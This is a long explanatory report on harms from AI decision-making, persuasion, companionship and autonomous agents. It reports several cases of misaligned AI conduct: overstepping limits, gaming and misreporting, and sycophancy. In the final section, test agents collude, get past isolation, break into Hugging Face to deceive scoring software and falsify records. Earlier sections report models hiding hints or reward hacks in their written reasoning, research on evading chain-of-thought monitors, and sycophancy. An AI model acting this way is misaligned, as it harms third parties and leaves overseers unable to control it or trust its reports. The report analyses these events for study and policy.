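Much of the damage came from the law and from officials, not from the algorithm. If a family received €10,000 but failed to pay €300 of its share of childcare costs, the authorities could demand the whole €10,000, although a proportionate correction would have been a few hundred euros. If they had also labelled the parents as fraudsters, a debt of more than €3,000 automatically counted as a sign of intent or gross negligence, which ruled out paying in instalments. Poorer families often owed more because they had received more. Officials were also under pressure to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection.

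The authorities also found targets without the model, by investigating whole childcare agencies. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised their treatment of 232 families identified through one such investigation. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. Some families had lost their homes, and some parents had divorced or fallen ill. These totals measure the harm from the whole policy, of which the model was one part. The model selected some of the families and treated foreign nationality as a reason for suspicion, and its opacity hid this from everyone involved.

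The scandal came to light slowly. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for parents at one childcare agency, spent years pressing for documents. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, and a few members of parliament, brought it to national attention from 2018. When some parents received their files in 2019, most of the text was blacked out. The Dutch data protection authority published its findings on the use of nationality only in July 2020. It found that the tax authorities had used nationality to score risk until October 2018. A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

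The authorities hid their use of the system from parents and kept information about it secret, while officials could not see the reasons for its results. Technical opacity probably mattered less, because investigators could establish the role of nationality once they had access. The authorities could have prevented much of the harm by answering parents' letters, even without understanding the model any better.

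The Netherlands is still debating data-driven fraud profiling. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to it because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. People subject to such decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

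Until 2023, companies could argue that this rule did not apply when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. The German credit agency SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman known in court as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that lenders make the decisions. Lenders generally do not know how the score was calculated, so if this argument had succeeded, neither company would have had to explain the refusal to her.

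The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the case was the court's first chance to interpret the ban on automated decisions. The court ruled that calculating a credit score is itself a decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it decides about a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The credit agency therefore has to meet the conditions for automated decisions itself. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

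The ruling depends on how companies use a score in practice, not on who formally makes the decision. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's ranking of job applicants could count as a decision if an employer nearly always follows it, though the case concerned only credit scores. An employer whose staff truly reconsider each ranking would have a good argument that the rule does not apply. Outsiders can hardly tell the two kinds of employer apart without a record of how often staff depart from the ranking.

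### What explanation a person is owed

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer's credit score was actually good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information, and another court then asked the CJEU what the company had to provide.

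According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that uses an automated system to assess a customer's credit must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because the customer may lack the skill to understand the formulas. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a customer who is told "you would have passed with two years at your current address instead of six months" can check whether six months is right and correct it if not.

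If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. This compromise is sensible because a judge can inspect a scoring formula without revealing it to competitors. But it helps only people willing to go to an authority or a court, and few would do so over a €10 phone contract.

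A deployer can find out how different data would have changed a result by changing one detail and running the model again, even if it doesn't understand how the model works. This works for a language model too, as long as the deployer has saved the exact input and can still use the same version. However, a language model may answer the same input differently each time, so a single changed answer proves little. If the model accepts an application in 62 of 100 runs with one postcode and 31 of 100 with another, that is much better evidence that the postcode affects the result.

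The AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by certain high-risk systems. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a person made the final choice. The right covers many cases that the ban on fully automated decisions leaves out.

### Gaps in assessment and redress

Explanations matter partly because organisations may not find these harms themselves. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed people who develop, sell or use AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. None of the providers and deployers interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, though some also checked for bias.

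The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the AI Act's duties on such assessments applied, so they do not show that anyone broke the law. They also covered only selected systems, so they cannot show how common the problem is. But where the problem exists, an organisation is less likely to notice a harm that its victims have missed.

FRA also warns about an exemption in the AI Act for systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as some that perform only a "preparatory task". Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify, and interviewees sometimes disagreed about whether the same system did. Software that assesses an asylum seeker's language to help establish where the person comes from may count as preparatory, yet an uncorrected error could lead to a wrongful refusal of asylum. Providers must register their use of the exemption in an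 EU database, but there is less transparency for systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control. The people affected by those systems are often poorly placed to complain.

In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that AI endangers the right to an effective remedy because organisations are not transparent about how they use AI in decisions and people lack effective ways to challenge those decisions. The harms it heard about included AI flagging workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Rijo (2026) points out in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that a worker who never learns that software was involved can hardly complain or claim compensation.

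The committee wants organisations to say when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and to explain what they use it for. It also wants a single independent body to which people can take their concerns. It warned that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself make human involvement meaningful. The Dutch case supports this, because the injustice continued for years even though officials reviewed the selected applications by hand.

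A duty to disclose could easily become a formality. If every letter from a bank says the bank "may use AI", customers learn almost nothing. They need to know whether AI affected the decision about them and whom to ask about it. The government's reply to the committee was due on 14 November 2026 but had not appeared by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which several campaign groups signed.

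### Asking a model for its reasons

An employer that used a chatbot to reject someone could ask it why, and would probably get a fluent and sensible answer. That answer need not describe the calculation that led to the decision, because a language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text.

Anthropic researchers found a clear example when they traced the internal activity of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it gave the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which it had learned to describe but had not used.

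Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This seems more promising because the text can influence the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether the written reasoning is complete. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

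| Model | Mentioned the hint, all types | Mentioned a hint from unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 19% |

In the last column, the prompt contained a statement that someone had gained unauthorised access to a system, followed by the answer, so the hint raised an ethical problem that a user would want to know about. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to choose the rewarded answer almost every time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

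These models date from early 2025, and a model can often answer such questions without reasoning step by step. Written reasoning is more informative on harder tasks. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found that models had great difficulty hiding a forbidden aim when they needed the written steps to achieve it. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore useful for catching complicated misbehaviour, such as an agent planning a break-in.

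Discrimination usually doesn't require complicated reasoning, since a model can react to a name on a CV without any intermediate steps. In the 2025 hiring experiment mentioned earlier, models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points, but their written reasoning contained no sign that race or sex had played a part. An employer that relied on this reasoning to check for bias would have found nothing wrong.

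People also give sincere but false reasons for their decisions, so this problem is not unique to models. But a model can produce a tidy justification for each of a million decisions at almost no cost. An official who reads one in a file may find it more convincing than no explanation, which is what the Dutch parents received.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity instead of what it writes. A common method is to break the activity down into patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a city or a grammatical rule. Researchers can then strengthen or suppress a pattern to test whether the output changes, which gives stronger evidence of cause than correlation alone.

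In a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and researchers could see it represent Texas before it answered "Austin". When they replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California, it answered "Sacramento". But their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours.

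*MIT Technology Review* named interpretability research one of its ten breakthrough technologies of 2026. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team, one of the leading groups in the field, said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It now prefers methods that prove useful on specific tasks, even if they explain only part of what a model does.

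Reducing bias is one such task. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, who ran the hiring experiment, located the internal patterns linked to race and sex in several open-weight models and neutralised them. This typically cut the gap in interview rates to under one percentage point, whereas instructions not to discriminate had not worked reliably. OpenAI's work on the pattern linked to villainous characters is similar.

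These methods can find and reduce a tendency across many decisions, but they do not yet give a rejected applicant a complete and reliable explanation of any single decision. They also require access to a model's internal activity. A company that uses a commercial model through its provider does not have this access, and neither do the applicants it rejects.

### Whether algorithms are easier to examine than people

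*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that human judgement is more opaque than algorithms, the reverse of the usual complaint. A recruiter who prefers men may not know it, may sincerely give another reason, and cannot repeat a decision with only the applicant's sex changed. Courts therefore have to guess at motives from scattered remarks and statistics.

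An investigator can examine the data an algorithm learned from, the outcome it was built to predict and the inputs it uses. The investigator can also rerun a decision with only the name changed, as in the hiring audits described earlier. Even the Dutch scandal gives this argument some support. The question about citizenship was written into the model, where the data protection authority eventually found it. An official's private suspicion of foreigners might have left no such record.

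Kleinberg and colleagues said their claim holds only if someone keeps the training data, the trained algorithm and a record of the designers' choices, and if investigators have the right to see them. These conditions are often not met. In the Workday case, for example, a judge let the company keep its bias-testing data confidential.

The argument also fits general-purpose models less well than the hiring algorithms Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind. A developer who builds a hiring tool has to choose what it should predict, such as first-year sales, and an investigator can ask whether that choice was fair. A language model is trained to predict text, so there may be no such choice to examine. An employer using the model usually has no access to its training data. An investigator can still repeat the decision with one detail changed, but only if the employer recorded the full prompt, model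 version and settings, and the provider has not withdrawn that version by the time the case reaches court.

The AI Act partly requires such records. Providers of high-risk systems must keep their technical documentation for ten years, but deployers must keep the logs under their control for only six months, unless another law requires longer. If the Dutch tax authorities had kept logs for only six months, the log of a 2014 decision to stop a family's payments could have been deleted more than five years before the data protection authority published its findings.

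## Human-like conversation: persuasion and emotional reliance

A chatbot can influence people's decisions by talking to them. Unlike a television advertisement, which gives every viewer the same message, it can ask why someone disagrees and answer each objection. A good salesperson can do this too, but a chatbot can do it with millions of people at once, at any hour, without losing patience.

People also tend to treat anything that converses as a person, even when they know it isn't one. In the 1960s, users confided in ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their own statements into questions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of this group had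 used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT rather than companionship apps.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. It can arise from a common form of post-training in which the model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward usually combines several signals, which may include users' approval.

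Suppose a user asks a model about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 9 points on the developer's main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 10. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward and user ratings for the rest, the honest answer wins by 8 points to 6. If each counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

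OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that reached ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

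OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April and said it would add tests for sycophancy. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to find this fault, because many users like a model that agrees with them.

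Early approval is also a poor guide to what people will like later. Kirk and colleagues made five versions of an open-weight model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned people to talk to one of them every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. A developer who relied on first impressions would overestimate how much people want a warm chatbot.

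Social networks have a similar problem when they promote whatever gets the most clicks. Sycophancy extends this problem to private advice, where a model can agree with a user's particular grievance or delusion and nobody else is there to object.

### AI against debate champions and canvassers

Sycophancy influences people without anyone intending it, but someone can also instruct a model to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

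In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated the policy again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group |
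|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at points in their own past conversations. Their results improved slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

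The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

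In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence. The experiment measured actual behaviour, though giving away a £1 bonus is much easier than changing a vote.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments five to ten months later. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

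### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in such experiments are paid to discuss an assigned topic. Ordinary users choose their own topics and can leave, so a provider that wanted to influence them might have its chatbot slip arguments into conversations about other subjects. A clumsy example came in May 2025, when Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, which people noticed almost immediately.

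Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler approach. They built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in three US states. The voters used it for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks:

- The first group's chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
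- The second group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the covert effect was just detectable at 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's 0.36.

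One reason for the gap is that the covert arguments reached few people. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and conversation suggestions after five weeks to prompt it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a persuasive message and accepting it, and the covert chatbot did poorly on both. Being in the covert group raised the chance of encountering the assigned argument by about half. Among people who encountered it because they were in the covert group, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations. Limited reach therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and weak messages for a factor of about five.

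The covert messages were weak partly because they were short, with about 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably matters too, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while many covert messages were weeks old by the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did, it would eventually shrink from 21 points to about 3. The difference in lasting influence may therefore be much smaller than 1 point against 21, though nobody has measured it.

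The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the second group did and was a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people but lose more customers.

### Elections and freedom of thought

Chatbots that openly try to persuade people can shift their political views for a while. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots often moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 points or more. Campaigns have long paid canvassers to have extended personal conversations with voters, because advertising has only small effects. AI expands this old form of influence by making such conversations much cheaper. It could also help small charities and local campaigns that cannot afford canvassers.

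Getting voters to discuss politics with a chatbot is harder than persuading them once they do. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. People who raise politics with a chatbot are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

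Even a small effect from covert persuasion could matter in a close election. Suppose 40% of voters use the same chatbot, and its covert arguments move 1% of those users from one candidate to the other. That switches 0.4% of all votes and shifts the margin by 0.8 percentage points. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income as their topic because views on it should be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

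Covert persuasion threatens freedom of thought even when it changes few minds, because people cannot weigh an argument fairly if they don't know someone is trying to persuade them. The EU AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A one-point shift in opinion might not meet that test for any individual, but it could affect a whole country.

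Auditors can look for covert persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. They could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political. This would work less well if a provider targeted only certain users. Auditors also cannot easily monitor models that a campaign runs itself, and the campaign does not need a leading model. In an earlier study with nearly 77,000 participants, researchers could fine-tune very small models to be as persuasive as huge ones, according to the University of Oxford.

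Researchers have not yet measured how often voters have persuasive conversations with AI, whether repeated open conversations have a cumulative effect, or whether these conversations change votes. As with medical advice, good test results show what a model can do but not what happens when people use it as they like.

### Companionship in randomised trials

A chatbot can also change how people spend their time and whom they confide in. Research on this is easy to misread because lonely people are more likely to seek out a companion chatbot. In a randomised trial, participants are randomly assigned to chatbots, so differences between the groups are unlikely to reflect how lonely people were at the start.

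Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the best-known trial, a joint project of OpenAI and MIT, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

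Compared with the text group, both voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who discussed personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but slightly less dependent. The researchers adjusted for the time people spent chatting, which depended on their group, so even these comparisons are not purely randomised.

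The finding that attracted most concern is only a correlation. Participants who chatted for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so something else could explain the link. For example, someone who lost a partner during the month might have both chatted more and become lonelier. The trial also cannot show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because every participant used one.

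Kirk and colleagues' trial gives firmer evidence about how a chatbot's personality affects users. Warm versions made people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship than cold versions did. They had no detectable effect on loneliness, anxiety, depression or general wellbeing, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small average effects over four weeks. Moderately warm versions created the strongest attachment, and typical models released in 2025 were close to that level of warmth.

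Some people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. The estimate is based on questionnaire answers, not medical diagnoses, so it is not an addiction rate.

Trials comparing chatbots with other activities have had mixed results on loneliness. Earlier experiments found that an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and did so consistently over a week. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a friendly chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student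 became less lonely.

The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which a companion chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Purpose-built products may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial in which a wellbeing app increased students' sense of belonging, while the control group's stayed about the same.

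Some trials found that chatbots benefit lonely people, but the students' results suggest that a chatbot is a poor substitute when another person is available. Many lonely people have nobody to text, and for them a chatbot may be better than nothing.

### Companion users over a year

Trials lasting a few weeks could miss harms that develop slowly. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended, a year later, to use them more for companionship and to confide in them more. This heavier continued use was associated with less time spent with other people in person and lower wellbeing.

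The pattern is consistent with chatbots displacing human contact but does not prove it. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, human contact and wellbeing in the same survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing their friends less. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey, and the associations were weak. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on another year-long study, of adults in four countries, which found signs of a cycle in which loneliness predicted turning to chatbots for companionship, and this use predicted more loneliness.

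These findings suggest that most people's wellbeing changes little over a few weeks, but a minority may become dependent, and averages can hide serious harm to a few people. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues saw no clear evidence as of early 2026 that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem, but they also noted a lack of systematic studies.

Compulsive use of conversational AI resembles a familiar problem with social media. Emotional attachment to a product that answers, remembers and appears to care is closer to a new risk. People have long felt close to singers and fictional characters, but neither could reply to them privately and ask about their day.

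### Lawsuits over users' deaths

Several families blame chatbots for a relative's suicide. Courts have to consider whether a company designed its product carelessly and whether the design caused a particular death. They can't settle either question from experiments with average users or from OpenAI's estimate that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to a chatbot playing a fictional character, that it had had sexual conversations with him, and that the company had released a dangerous product to children without adequate safeguards. Character Technologies argued the US constitution's protection of free speech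 covered the chatbot's output. Google said it had not created or managed the app.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the claims go ahead, including those against Google. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed claims that the app was a defective product. In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, on terms that are not public. The court did not decide what caused Setzer's death.

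Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, four months earlier (*Raine v. OpenAI*). He had begun using ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, for schoolwork and later confided in it. His parents allege that it validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to encourage emotional dependence and rushed its safety testing.

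OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In November 2025, it argued that he had broken its terms of use, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. If the last claim is correct, the safeguards sometimes worked, but other replies may still have been unsafe. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

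The Raine case appears not to have reached a verdict by December 2026, but many similar lawsuits have followed. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a San Francisco judge approved handling 12 such cases jointly. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a separate lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

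*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight lawsuits that state attorneys general filed on 14 October, accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI's account of the withdrawn update partly supports the states on sycophancy, but it describes a mistake in training, not a plan to create dependence.

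### Private conversations as an asset

People tell companion chatbots things that they might never post online or tell a friend. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt comfortable sharing personal information even with the cold versions, and slightly more comfortable with the warm ones. Human-like conversation therefore produces unusually intimate records, which the company still holds after the user stops using the chatbot.

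A company's bankruptcy can put such records up for sale. Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Attorneys general from 42 states objected to treating users' conversations as something to sell, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needs a court's approval.

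The privacy harm from bankrupt companies selling customer data is older than chatbots, but chatbot conversations can reveal more than a shop's record of what someone bought. They may include a person's sexual fantasies or thoughts of suicide. Character.AI says that the accounts and data of under-18s will not go to the buyer. The buyer would receive adults' conversations, though those users did not choose to share them with it.

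## Autonomy: systems that act with little human involvement

A chatbot that only produces text does most of its harm through the people who read its replies, whereas an agent can also do harm directly, such as by sending an email, deleting a file or submitting a form.

### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and a program that connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The program runs the model in a loop:

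1. A user sets a goal, such as booking a hotel in Lyon for under €120.
2. The model plans how to reach the goal and chooses an action.
3. The program carries out the action through a tool, for example by opening a booking site.
4. The program passes the result back to the model, in this case a list of rooms.
5. The model chooses its next action in light of the result, and the loop repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit.

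People do not have to do anything after the first step, but a deployer can make the program wait for approval before certain actions, such as payments.

If a chatbot recommends a hotel room for the wrong night, the user can notice before paying, whereas an agent may already have paid for it. An agent's mistakes also build up, because each step starts from the results of the last one. After misreading the date, an agent may go on to book a train and email colleagues about the wrong day. Its mistakes can also harm people who never chose to use the system, such as those colleagues or the owner of a website that the agent damages.

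### How errors build up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes n steps without an error with probability pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. If developers cut its error rate from 1% to 0.1%, it can take 1,000 steps with about the same chance of success.

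Real agents depart from this formula, partly because they correct themselves. If a program an agent wrote crashes, the agent can read the error message and try again. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of those errors in time would complete 100 steps successfully about 90% of the time. Self-correction works for computer code, but not for actions that cannot be undone, such as sending an email.

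Errors are also not independent. Suppose an agent handles nine tasks in ten perfectly but misunderstands the tenth and gets one step in ten wrong on that task. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks without error. Each failed task contains about ten errors, and a user who has just seen nine perfect results has little reason to check the next one.

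An agent that corrects itself, for example by looking for another route when a page fails to load, is more useful than one that gives up. But it may also try to get around a deliberate restriction.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Nobody told the agents to attack it, whereas people directed the AI attacks described earlier.

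OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software weaknesses by having each agent break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the tests without many of its products' safeguards to find out what the models could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

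For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of the evaluator METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

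The agents' apparent motive was more to learn how the test was scored than to steal answers. They had already found a shortcut to the proof they needed. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to disqualify anyone who used the shortcut, so they looked for ways to deceive the software. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for the shortcut, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

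Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% joined in among the 533 that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours beforehand. Nagaraj and Lee predict a similar pattern among finance agents that share a model, with harm growing as the agents defer more to one another.

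The numbers are estimates. Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records, and they say these agents were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also made small falsifications in about 7% of the records. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered, agreed the questions with the investigators and could remove confidential details, though the investigators say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI's own account matches theirs on the main events, so there is little reason to doubt that those events happened.

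### Harm and legal consequences

Hugging Face's first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials but no tampering with the public models on its platform. The company rebuilt the affected machines and advised users to replace their access tokens. It later said that the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into OpenAI's own research systems and systems belonging to users of two other services.

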